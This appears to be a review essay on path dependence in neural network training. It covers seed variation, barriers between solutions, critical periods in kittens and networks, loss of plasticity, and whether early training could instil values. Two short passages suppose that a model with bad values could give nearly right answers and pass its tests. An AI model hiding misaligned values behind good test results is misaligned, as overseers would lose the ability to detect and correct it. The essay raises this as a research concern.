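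λ times the sum of the step sizes, which determines how much history remains in the two-weight model, was also a good guide to how much of the gap remained here. When it was about 0.94, 17.4 points of the gap remained, and when it was 4.7, less than one point did. The two-weight model would retain 39% and 1% of the history at these values. But Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, removed most of the gap without any penalty, so a penalty isn't the only thing that can erase history.

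What a network learns first may affect it for longer than the overall size of its starting weights does. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of networks with the same starting weights to read handwritten digits. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then practised on all ten digits, with the same pictures in the same sequence. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracy came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. They still gave different answers for about 3% of the test pictures, and this disagreement hardly changed in five pairs that Mutlu trained for 50,000 more steps.

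Mutlu used no penalty on large weights, the condition under which the two-weight model suggests history should last. The consequences were also small, since a new classifier did equally well on either twin's internal features once it had 500 labelled examples of each digit.

Training history can also be stored outside the weights. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2025), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that many training methods keep a running average of recent slopes. If each step retains 90% of the old average, a slope loses half its influence after about seven steps, so the average can't carry an early lesson through a long run. But an experimenter who forgets to reset the average between phases, as Mutlu did remember to do, may mistake a brief effect for a lasting one.

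### Equal scores, different rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found a larger difference between runs that looked alike. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random initial weights of a small new layer that gave the answer.

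On ordinary test questions, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then asked whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". It doesn't, but a model that only checks whether the two sentences contain the same words will answer that it does. On questions of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. As in the parcel example, two rules gave the same answer on nearly all the training data, and different runs learned different ones.

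Guessing would have scored 50%, so even the best run had hardly mastered the difference between subject and object. The runs were reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories of question that McCoy and colleagues designed to expose such shortcuts, so the choice of seed made a large difference only in one area where the data gave little guidance.

Test scores can also exaggerate the differences between runs, because every test has a limited number of questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 points if the test had unlimited questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Most of the smaller model's variation therefore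 came from which questions happened to be on the test, while most of the larger model's reflected real differences between runs.

### Barriers between solutions

To find out whether two networks have reached the same kind of solution, researchers can mix their weights. If A and B are the full lists of weights, they test the networks

αA + (1 − α)B

for values of α between 0 and 1. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss of a mixture exceeds the corresponding average of the losses of A and B. If there is no barrier, the networks have linear mode connectivity, and researchers say that they lie in the same basin.

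Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, applied this test to McCoy and colleagues' 100 models. They compared the five that relied least on shared words with the five that relied most. Models within each group mixed well, but barriers separated the groups, even though the researchers measured the loss on ordinary questions. They found similar clusters in models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing.

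As training on that second task continued, models near the edge of the worse cluster drifted towards the better one, while those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it. This is good evidence that the clusters are stable, and it suggests that an early check could predict which rule a model will end up with, at least in fine-tuning.

But a barrier is an imperfect sign of different behaviour. The parcel models (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) differ on other inputs, but there is no barrier between them on the final training data, because their average, (0.75, 0.25), is also perfect there. Since the loss is flat between them, a penalty can slowly push one towards the other. There can also be a barrier between models that behave identically. If a model predicts a·b·x and the target is x, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same predictions for every input, yet halfway between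 them both weights are zero and the model always predicts zero. Even when a barrier blocks the straight path between two models, a curved path may avoid it.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, used barriers to find out when a network's course becomes fixed. They copied an image classifier during training, altered one copy slightly and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier at the end. The same changes had much less effect once 0.5% of the training was over, and halfway through, only very large changes had any effect. The researchers also tried rearranging the units of one copy to match the other, in case both had learned the same solution with their units in a different order, but this didn't lower the barriers.

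Penalties on large weights and the Adam method made the copies more likely to separate, although they erased the effect of the starting weights' size in Das and colleagues' experiment. The two findings are compatible because training can bring every network to the same accuracy while small chance differences still determine which of many equally accurate solutions each one reaches. So even when training erases one effect of a network's history, others may remain.

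The timing that Kwok and colleagues reported may also not apply to everything a network learns. LeDoux argues that data order influences a feature most while that feature is forming. In the clock arithmetic experiment, the network found its main circle in the first three passes. A large model forms new features throughout training, so it may have many sensitive moments instead of a single early one.

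### Pretraining the same model many times

Fine-tuning is short and starts from shared weights, so it may be a poor guide to pretraining. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) brings together 50 pretraining runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run had its own starting weights and its own ordering of the same 300 billion tokens of text.

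The runs were very similar in most respects. Their abilities improved at the same points, and only two of the 50 had clearly unusual final scores. But the models agreed only moderately on individual questions, with a kappa of about 0.5:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On questions with four equally popular answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Some of this disagreement probably comes from guessing, since the models were small and several of the tests were too hard for them.

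Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities from five of the runs at each size. Up to step 16, all the models gave nearly equal probabilities to every token. By step 256 they had become much more alike, because they had all learned how common each word is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000 as they began to use the context, although all were getting better at prediction. After that they slowly became more similar again.

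The larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they started. Predictions of common words and grammatical words such as "the" converged well, but predictions of rare words ended up further apart than before training. This suggests that scale and plentiful data reduce path dependence. However, the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and a model's values might depend on situations rare in its training data.

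In a third set of runs, every model went through the same temporary stage. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines nine versions of the 160-million-parameter model, three varying in the overall seed, three in data order and three in starting weights. At one point in training, all nine scored well below chance on a test involving a repeated name, with an average accuracy of 27.7%. Replacing the second occurrence with a different name reduced the problem in every run. Testing any of these models at that point would have revealed a reliable tendency that soon disappeared.

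Results are less consistent when developers intervene early. In pre-pretraining, a model trains on an artificial language, such as strings of matching brackets, before it sees any ordinary text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested this on 154-million-parameter models with three runs of each setup. For English, most of the artificial languages helped in all three runs, but for some other natural languages the same pre-pretraining helped one run and hurt another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that at 3 billion parameters the effect had the same direction and a similar size across three seeds. The larger model's training also used large batches, which make each step less noisy, so size alone may not explain its greater consistency.

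### A lottery that the loss doesn't reveal

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, November 2026) reported much stronger path dependence. The researchers pretrained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never saw the cities' coordinates and had to infer a map from the statements. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between pairs of lines joining cities. The fine-tuning examples used either cities in the Americas or cities elsewhere, and the test mixed the two groups.

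The models' final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but their best accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 scored 30% or more. Neither a low pretraining loss nor a good score on angles within one group of cities distinguished these 15 from the rest; the typical model reached 89% on those angles. The fine-tuning seed made much less difference than the pretraining seed, except for models near the borderline.

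The researchers also tested whether the models' internal maps were responsible. They trained two poor models to match a good model's internal activity, and continued this matching during fine-tuning. This raised the poor models' accuracy to 27% and 28%. Training a poor model to match the good one's *outputs* instead left it at about 7%. This difference is strong evidence that pretraining had left something inside the models that didn't show in their behaviour but determined how they generalised from later training.

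These were very small models in an artificial world, and learning to place cities on a map may be unusually sensitive to chance. However, Yang and Park got a similar result by transferring internal activity between two of the 160-million-parameter models from the PolyPythias collection, which raised accuracy from 25.6% to 40.3% on a test that requires combining two facts. The main lesson for the shaping claim is that two models can look equally good after an early stage and still respond very differently to the same later training.

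### Blocking an early feature

Seed studies show that runs differ, but not which early event caused the difference. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) interfered with an early event directly. Early in pretraining, BERT models suddenly develop attention heads that link words by grammar, for example a verb to its object. An attention head determines which other words the model draws on when it processes a given word. Soon after these heads appear, the models begin to do well on tests of grammar.

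To block these attention heads, the researchers added a penalty to the loss whenever the model attended to a grammatically related word. Models trained with the penalty throughout never learned the more complex grammar, so the heads were necessary for it. When the researchers removed the penalty after 3,000 steps, the models did slightly better than normal ones at first, apparently because they had learned other useful patterns in the meantime. This advantage faded with longer training.

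Models without the grammar heads found an alternative strategy at around step 6,000. If the penalty that blocked the heads continued beyond that point, the models had trouble developing them even after it ended. Whether the penalty had a lasting effect therefore depended on what the model had learned by the time it ended.

### Features that appear on schedule

Other circuits, such as induction heads, appear in nearly every run. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Aunt Petra" and the word "Aunt" comes up again, the head makes "Petra" more likely. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that these heads form suddenly, after about 2.5 billion tokens, in models of different sizes. van der Wal and colleagues saw their models begin to give better than random answers at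 about the same point, and Fehlauer and colleagues found that their models started to converge again around the time the heads formed.

In a comment on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, Neel Nanda, who worked on the induction head study, called its result a mark against path dependence. The result does count against path dependence for induction heads. Repeated phrases occur in almost every document, so every run gets the same strong pressure to learn how to use them. The training data give much less guidance about sentences whose subject and object swap places, and the runs differed in how they handled those.

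Training can also replace an early solution, as it does in grokking, when a network suddenly improves on new examples long after it has learned its training examples. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on tables of clock arithmetic. One network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but needed almost a million to do as well on new ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues later examined a network that learned clock addition this way. It first memorized the answers, then gradually built the method based on circles while still using the memorized answers. Finally, a penalty on large weights removed the memorized part.

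After 1,000 steps the network had only memorized, so a check at that point would not have shown how the finished network would work. Training later removed the memorization, but the choice of circles lasted, and networks with different seeds settled on different sets. A penalty on large weights can remove a solution that needs larger weights than its rival, but it is unlikely to remove one that is as good as the alternatives.

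### Training as sampling

On a rival account, the path hardly matters because training acts like a random draw in which simple solutions have better odds. Imagine setting a network's weights at random a billion times and noting which rule it follows each time. Some rules will come up far more often than others, and researchers including Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Chris Mingard have found that these are mostly simple ones. The share of settings that produce a rule f is its prior probability, P(f). If training picks fairly among the settings that fit the data perfectly, the chance of ending up with f is

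P(f | data) = P(f) ÷ total P of all the rules that fit

and zero if f doesn't fit. If two rules fit, and random settings produce one 1,000 times for every 10 times they produce the other, training will find the first about 99% of the time. This would give Hebbar and Hubinger their closed-form bias, since the odds depend on the rules and the data and not on the order of learning. In 2021 Mingard and colleagues reported that the rules small image classifiers learned by ordinary training came up about as often as this account predicts.

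Differences between seeds don't refute the sampling account. If two rules have odds of 60 to 40, runs will often differ even if nothing early in training caused the difference. McCoy and colleagues' results could partly reflect this kind of chance. Experiments that change the order of training or temporarily block a feature are a better test, because a fair draw from the solutions that fit all the data would give the same odds with or without these changes. Mutlu's twins and the long block in BERT both suggest that the sampling account is incomplete.

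In the parcel example, a learner that weighed all the evidence equally would remember the early parcels of average size and reach (1, 0) whichever phase came first. Gradient descent reaches (1, 0) in one order but (1, 0.5) in the other. With a penalty, it can even drift away from the right answer after finding it, because nothing in the current data keeps it there.

Das and colleagues found that their networks generalized best with training recipes that erased the effect of the starting weights' size, and worst with those that preserved it. They conclude that in practice the useful preference for simple rules comes mainly from training, and much less from the random starting weights. If so, researchers could still predict the final result without following every step, but they would have to study the whole training recipe.

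### Why a simple solution may come first

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, adds an account of stages to the idea of sampling. It applies to models in which many different weights give the same predictions, as they do in neural networks. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain how the theory compares two regions of possible weights after n examples. Each region has a cost of approximately

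cost = n × loss + c × ln n

and a region's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises. The number c is the local learning coefficient. It measures complexity, and it is lower for solutions in broad, flat basins, where many nearby settings of the weights do almost equally well.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a c of 10, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.05 and a c of 60.

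| Examples | Cost of the simple solution | Cost of the accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 169 | 464 |
| 9,118 | 1,003 | 1,003 |
| 20,000 | 2,099 | 1,594 |

At first the simple solution is overwhelmingly more likely, even though it makes more mistakes. Its disadvantage in total loss grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of n, so after about 9,100 examples the more complex solution becomes more likely. The change can be abrupt because a solution's probability depends exponentially on the sum of its total loss and complexity penalty.

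If training follows these odds, with later steps corresponding to larger values of n, every run should pass through similar stages and switch away from the simple solution at a similar time. A check before the switch would then be misleading in every run. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also worry that training might end before the switch, while the simple solution is still the more likely one. That solution might represent bad values that happen to give nearly the right answers.

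They acknowledge that the theory describes ideal Bayesian learning, and that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights. An ideal learner moves to the better solution as soon as the evidence favours it, wherever that solution lies, but a real network has to get there in small steps from its current weights. If there is a barrier in the way, as there seemed to be for some of Juneja and colleagues' models, the network may keep its early solution long after the theory predicts it should change.

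## Critical periods and developmental bottlenecks

A network can keep an early solution without harm if the alternatives are equally good, like the circles in clock arithmetic. A developmental bottleneck is more serious because it is a stage that all later learning has to pass through. Whatever the learner misses or gets wrong there limits the finished system, even if later training is excellent. Unlike the genomic bottleneck, which limits what an animal inherits, a developmental bottleneck limits what a learner can make of its experience.

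### Three kinds of bottleneck

One kind of developmental bottleneck is a period after which a learner can no longer make full use of some experience. A kitten that can't see through one eye during its second month will see badly with that eye for life, while a grown cat that temporarily loses the use of an eye suffers far less.

A missing prerequisite can also delay whatever depends on it. A child who can't read learns little from books, but one who learns to read at twelve can start learning from them then.

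The last kind is a shortage of capacity. A small network may use so many of its units to fit early data that it has trouble fitting later data, as happened with some small image classifiers that began by memorizing nonsense.

The remedy depends on the kind of developmental bottleneck. Reading lessons help at any age, but later visual experience doesn't fully restore sight to a kitten's eye that was deprived of vision early in life. A bottleneck caused by limited capacity should disappear in a larger network.

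A developmental stage is a bottleneck if disturbing it causes a deficit that later normal training doesn't repair. To test for one, an experimenter has to disturb the stage, give the learner as much normal training afterwards as an undisturbed learner gets, and continue until neither improves. If the disturbed learner catches up, the stage came early but wasn't a bottleneck. To show that a critical period has ended, the experimenter must also show that the same disturbance does less harm when it comes later.

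### Closing one eye

The classic evidence comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who stitched one eye of newborn kittens shut in the early 1960s. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that after at least a month, over 98% of the cells they recorded in the primary visual cortex no longer responded to that eye. Although the eye had only been covered, the kittens were very clumsy when they had to use it. *Against cortical reorganisation* recounts that the cells' responses changed far less when the researchers did the same to an adult cat.

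Hubel and Wiesel (1970), in *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure*, closed one eye in kittens of different ages to find when the critical period begins and ends. Susceptibility began suddenly near the start of the fourth week and stayed high for several weeks. Closing an eye at four months or later caused no detectable lasting damage. Movshon (1976) notes that reopening the eye after the critical period brought little recovery in the cortex, even when the kitten had to rely on that eye.

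Closing both eyes did less damage than closing one, and more than half of the cells still responded to both eyes. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that the eyes compete for cells, so a closed eye loses its connections partly because the open one takes them over.

*A Critical Look at Critical Periods* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that competition explains only part of this. Each half of the brain gets signals from both eyes, but mostly from the eye on the opposite side. In mice, the response to that eye falls by the same amount whether experimenters close it alone or close both, so competition between the eyes doesn't cause the drop. Only the connections from the eye on the same side develop competitively. Gorzek and Trachtenberg also doubt that the critical period has a real beginning, since vision shapes the cortex from the moment the eyes open. In their view, a critical period is defined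 by its end, which leaves its changes permanent. They think this permanence is useful because later stages of vision need stable early ones to build on.

### What people recover after late cataract surgery

Nobody would do such an experiment on children, but some are born with dense cataracts and wait years for surgery. *Learning to see after early and extended blindness* (May, Arach and colleagues, 2022) reviews 42 studies of people who lost their sight in their first year and regained it at least two years later, in one case after 52 years.

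These people could generally judge colours, recognize simple shapes, tell a face from something else and recognize how a living thing was moving. They had lasting trouble with fine detail, faint contrast, the overall direction of many moving dots, and coordinating hand and eye. They probably also had trouble with complex objects and with telling faces apart. The 149 people with usable records needed letters about 11 times as large as people with normal sight need. Those who had been blind longer tended to see worse, but the length of blindness accounted for only about 12% of the variation. Once May and colleagues allowed for it, extra years of seeing made no significant difference.

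Learning to see therefore has more than one window. Some abilities may also have built on a little early experience, because even a dense cataract lets light through. The timing of blindness matters as well as its duration. Each extra week of blindness in the first three or four months markedly worsens later sight, according to *An electrophysiological biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients*, while children whose cataracts develop later do much better. A cataract in one eye is especially harmful, as expected if the two eyes compete. *Longitudinal Visual Recovery and Exploratory Neuroimaging Findings in Pediatric Deprivation Amblyopia* cites a trial in which only 25% of children treated for a cataract in one eye reached 20/40 vision or better.

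Surgery is still worthwhile long after infancy. *Bridging neurobiological mechanisms and translational applications in cognitive science* describes patients aged 7 to 17 who improved significantly after operations. Brain pathways for later stages of vision changed a good deal, while those nearest the eyes changed little.

Early blindness can also damage an ability that hasn't appeared yet, which researchers call a sleeper effect. *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability* studied how people link a touch on the skin to a location in the space they see. Many participants regained their sight in early childhood, before sighted children make this link automatically, yet their early blindness still affected how they made it. The usual explanation is that they lacked brain structures that the later ability needs. If so, the sensitive period for developing those structures had ended,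 and later practice couldn't make up for their absence.

### Blurring a network's early pictures

Biologists usually attribute critical periods to chemical changes that make an ageing brain less able to rewire itself. Neural networks have no such chemistry, but Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found a similar critical period in networks that classify small photographs. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each photograph from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a certain number of passes through the data, they switched to clear photographs and trained for 160 more passes, so every network got as much training on clear photographs as one that had never seen blurred ones.

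If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network's final error was much higher, up to three times the normal level. The researchers then tried 40 passes of blur at different points in training. The blur did the most harm when it started around pass 30, while the network was improving quickly, and little or none when it came late. Other experiments suggest that early blur may be useful if it is brief.

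Networks that started with upside-down pictures or scrambled labels soon recovered, so an early disturbance doesn't always create a bottleneck. Random noise in place of pictures did lasting harm, though less than blur did. A network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but it learns from blur that they have no fine detail. Blur did more harm to deeper networks. The critical period also appeared when the training steps stayed the same size, so it doesn't depend on the common practice of shrinking them over time.

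To explain this, Achille and colleagues measured the Fisher information of the weights, F, which indicates how much the network's output depends on each connection. For a small change in one weight,

change in predictions ∝ F × (change in weight)²

If one connection has 100 times the F of another, the same small change to its weight alters the predictions 100 times as much. Total F across the connections rose steeply early in training, then fell even as accuracy kept rising slowly. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with total F.

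Networks trained on blurred pictures came to depend mostly on their top layer, since the lower layers received little detail. The important connections shifted towards the middle layers if clear pictures were introduced early enough, but stayed where they were if the change came late. Achille and colleagues call this failure to shift a loss of "information plasticity". The measurements fit that account, but they are correlations, so the fall in Fisher information might accompany the loss of plasticity without causing it.

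### A race between two pathways

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found critical periods in a system simple enough to analyse with equations. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. The researchers gave the network two pathways, A and B, like two eyes, whose contributions add up to the output, then stopped B from learning for a while.

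For a single feature of the data, each pathway's contribution is roughly the product of its weights, one for each layer. A weight's speed of learning is

speed = product of the pathway's other weights × remaining error

Suppose the contributions should add up to 1, and that when B starts learning again, every weight in A is 0.8 and every weight in B is 0.1. With one layer there are no other weights to multiply by, so both pathways learn equally fast. With two layers, A learns 8 times as fast (0.8 ÷ 0.1), and with four it learns 512 times as fast (0.8³ ÷ 0.1³). A then removes nearly all of the error before B's weights change much, which leaves B little error to learn from.

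Kleinman and colleagues confirmed this in a network with four layers in each pathway. When they blocked pathway B for the first 150 passes, pathway A learned every feature. Blocking B for 150 passes late in training made no difference. When they blocked B early and also permanently disabled one feature in A, B learned only that feature. Similarly, in a 1972 experiment on kittens, the covered eye kept some function in the region where the experimenter had damaged the open eye's retina.

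The linear network still gives the right output after its early deprivation. As with the kittens, the damage appears only when someone tests the neglected pathway alone. B can still learn, and would if any error remained. This therefore differs from a general loss of the ability to learn, as *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) points out. Kleinman and colleagues found that pretraining can do similar harm between tasks, when unreliable features from the first task explain the second task's data well enough that the network never learns better ones.

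The race between pathways explains why depth makes critical periods more severe, but Gorzek and Trachtenberg's results in mice give reason to doubt that it fully explains critical periods in the brain. It also can't fully explain Achille and colleagues' result, because they blurred all of their networks' input and left no second pathway to take over.

### Switching languages

People who begin a second language after early childhood usually learn it less well. The cause might be innate changes in the brain or learning itself, which strengthens the connections that serve the first language until they resist change. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) tested the second idea on language models, which don't age. Delaying the second language didn't produce the human pattern unless the researchers made the weights harder to change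 partway through training.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, found an effect of early experience in speech recognition models. They imitated international adoption by training a model on German, for example, then switching it abruptly to French. It soon lost its German and ended up about as good at French as a model trained only on French, predicting the next piece of a word with 93.6% accuracy against 93.7%. But the earliest four of its 12 layers kept traces of German. Across the languages tested, such models relearned the lost language 14% faster than models new to it, and replacing their earliest layers removed at least a large part of this advantage.

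Plantinga and colleagues call this a critical-period effect and suggest that the lowest layers resist change because the layers above depend on them. That explanation fits the lasting harm from blur, which affects fine detail, and the quick recovery from upside-down pictures. But the early language wasn't a bottleneck, because it had a lasting effect without limiting how well the model learned the later one.

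### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn because it has been training for a long time, whatever its early data. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The networks classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, and some did worse. This loss of plasticity is the opposite problem to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier.

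A learner can get worse with further training even when the task never changes. A simulated ant learning to walk on a floor with constant friction improved for about three million steps, then declined, and after 20 million steps it failed every time.

One cause is that units go dormant. If a unit outputs zero for every example, the gradients for its incoming weights are also zero, so those weights never change again. In a long series of tasks with scrambled pictures of digits, up to a quarter of the units died. The weights also grew, and the remaining units became more alike. To counter this, Dohare and colleagues repeatedly reset a few of the least-used units to new random weights, in one experiment about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates. Their networks then kept learning for as long as they were tested. A penalty on large weights also helped, but the Adam optimizer made the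 problem worse.

This loss of plasticity doesn't necessarily favor what the network learned first. In another test, the network received new classes of pictures five at a time while still training on the old ones, and a class's place in the order did not affect how well the network recognized it.

Large language models might have seemed immune. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. At intervals they copied the model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually got worse at this, but the larger ones held out longer. The decline began after about

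T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens.

The effects were small, often about one percent, and the formula is a rough fit to eight models. Three of the smaller models also declined when the researchers mixed the languages from the start, so the decline doesn't require abrupt changes of task. Nobody has found a single cause. Dormant units and growing weights accompanied the decline in only some models.

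*FIRE* (2026) reports that fully resetting a language model's weights did worse than continuing to train a model that had already lost some plasticity, while a partial reset that kept more of what the model had learned did better.

### When early data fills a small network

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested whether early data can use up capacity that later data needs. They call the harm primacy bias and measure it by training two copies of a model with N parameters. One starts on the target data, the other starts on different data, and then both get the same training, which is mostly on the target. Primacy sensitivity is the difference that remains:

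Δ(N) = final loss with other data first − final loss with target data first

Formally, Δ is the limit of this difference as training continues forever. In practice, Harwani and Zheng train until performance on the target stops changing. They measure classifiers by error rate, so if one copy ends with 9% errors and the other with 4%, Δ is 5 percentage points.

Their simplest experiments used small networks that learned to recognize handwritten digits, items of clothing or Japanese characters. The "other data" were real pictures with random labels, which a network can only memorize. The first phase lasted 30,000 updates and the second 120,000. In the second phase, every fourth update used a new set of randomly labelled pictures.

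Narrow networks trained first on random labels ended up clearly worse at the real task, although networks of the same size could learn it well when trained on it from the start. The gap shrank sharply as the networks got wider, and almost vanished in the widest. The early phase did lasting harm even though the narrow networks had mostly forgotten the random labels by the end.

To find out why width helped, Harwani and Zheng identified the most active units at the end of each phase and calculated

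overlap = units in both groups ÷ units in either group

If a layer has 1,000 units and each group contains the 100 most active, sharing 50 gives an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. Two groups chosen at random would share about 10, an overlap of 0.05, regardless of the layer's width. Both the reuse of units and the gaps were largest in narrow networks and generally fell with width. Harwani and Zheng infer that a wide network learns the new task largely with units that weren't used for the early data, while a narrow one has to retrain units that were. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by protecting or resetting particular units, and with the strictest definition of "most active" the overlap rose again in larger networks.

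Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Some saw English in the first half of training, and others saw code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, all of them trained on three parts English to one part of the other data. At every size, the models that began with other data finished with a substantially higher loss on English. Harwani and Zheng explain that the gap persisted because they gave larger models more data, so even the largest had little spare capacity.

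Their training schedule suggests a simpler explanation. The last row of this table is for their remedy, Exposure Therapy, which replaces 30% of updates with English ones throughout training.

| Training order | English in first half | English in second half | English overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Other data first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Other data first, with Exposure Therapy | 30% | 82.5% | 56% |

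The models that started with English saw more than twice as much of it as the others, so they might be better at English for that reason alone. Harwani and Zheng say that each half of training was largely long enough for learning to level off, which would weaken this objection. But it's hard to believe that learning leveled off on so little text. Larger models got more text, but not in proportion to their size. The smallest saw about 2.9 bytes per parameter and the billion-parameter model only about 1.4, compared with roughly 80 under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. A better test would give every model the same total amount of English and vary only when it came.

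The same doubt applies to the remedy, Exposure Therapy. It adds no training steps and no new text, since its English comes from a fixed tenth of the English data, which also remains in the normal training set. At all three sizes, it reduced the loss on English and on an even mixture of English and the other data. Part of the benefit could come from the more balanced mix of data, since the models trained on 56% English instead of 37.5%.

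Developers normally train on English first and specialized data later, so Harwani and Zheng also reversed the order. Early exposure to the specialized data still generally helped. But when they removed English entirely from the second half of training, early exposure made almost no difference to how well the 100-million-parameter models learned code or mathematics, though it still helped with German and Finnish.

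### Whether scale removes bottlenecks or moves them

The image experiments show that widening a network can remove a capacity bottleneck if the task stays the same. But developers seldom keep the task the same, because they use larger models to train on more data, and the extra data can use up the added capacity.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' formula suggests how this could happen with plasticity. It predicts that plasticity declines after about 1,800 tokens per parameter in a model with 1 billion parameters, but after only about 1,300 in one with 7 billion. A developer who trained both on 1,500 tokens per parameter would therefore stop before the decline in the small model and after it had begun in the large one. These predictions extrapolate well beyond the models used to derive the formula, but they are relevant to ordinary practice because commercial developers already train on hundreds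 or thousands of tokens per parameter.

Greater depth may make some bottlenecks worse, as it did for networks first trained on blurred pictures or with a blocked pathway. Harwani and Zheng's language models all had seven layers and differed only in width, so their results don't show the effect of added depth. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues increased both depth and width, and their larger models still kept their plasticity for longer. No comparable experiment has tested critical periods in large language models.

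Making a model larger doesn't help it acquire a missing prerequisite if the training data lacks what it needs to learn it. In a shuffled text collection, however, the prerequisite usually appears throughout, so a model can learn it late and then learn what depends on it.

Unlike someone raising a kitten, engineers can also return to an earlier copy of a network, reset some of its units or mix later material into the early data. They can therefore usually fix a bottleneck in an ability if someone notices it and they can pay for the fix. However, developers can only include later material early if they know what the model will need to learn.

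## Whether an upbringing could give a machine its values

Engineers can repair a missing ability once a test exposes it, but a system with bad values might pass its tests. Some researchers therefore want to teach values from the start. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, compare the usual practice of adding them in post-training to putting lipstick on a pig, and Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, compares it to civilizing an adult whom wolves had raised. They want machines to learn right and wrong as children do, while they are learning everything else. The argument for this has four premises:

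1. Human values depend heavily on early experience.
2. Engineers can reproduce that dependence in an artificial learner.
3. Values that a system acquires early survive its later learning.
4. They also survive large gains in ability.

If the first premise has a 70% chance of being true, and each later one has a 70% chance if those before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 24% (0.7⁴). The conclusion could still be true if the first premise is false, since a machine might depend on its upbringing more than a child does.

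### Children raised in institutions

In 2001 the Bucharest Early Intervention Project began a trial of foster care as an alternative to Romania's orphanages. It enrolled 136 children whose parents had abandoned them at birth or soon after. Researchers drew slips of paper from a hat to assign 68 to foster families and 68 to the usual care. The children were about 22 months old on average, and the researchers followed them to the age of 16 to 18. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combines 7,088 observations from those years.

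| Outcome | Foster care compared with usual care, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| IQ | 0.39 higher |
| Physical size | 0.28 higher |
| Symptoms of reactive attachment disorder, such as not seeking comfort | 0.61 lower |
| Symptoms of disinhibited social engagement, such as approaching strangers freely | 0.35 lower |
| Anxiety and low mood | 0.22 lower |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | 0.15 lower, possibly by chance |
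| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 0.05 lower, possibly by chance |

Because placement was random, these differences are strong evidence that early care matters. They probably understate its effect, since all but 13 of the children assigned to usual care had also moved to families by the age of 18.

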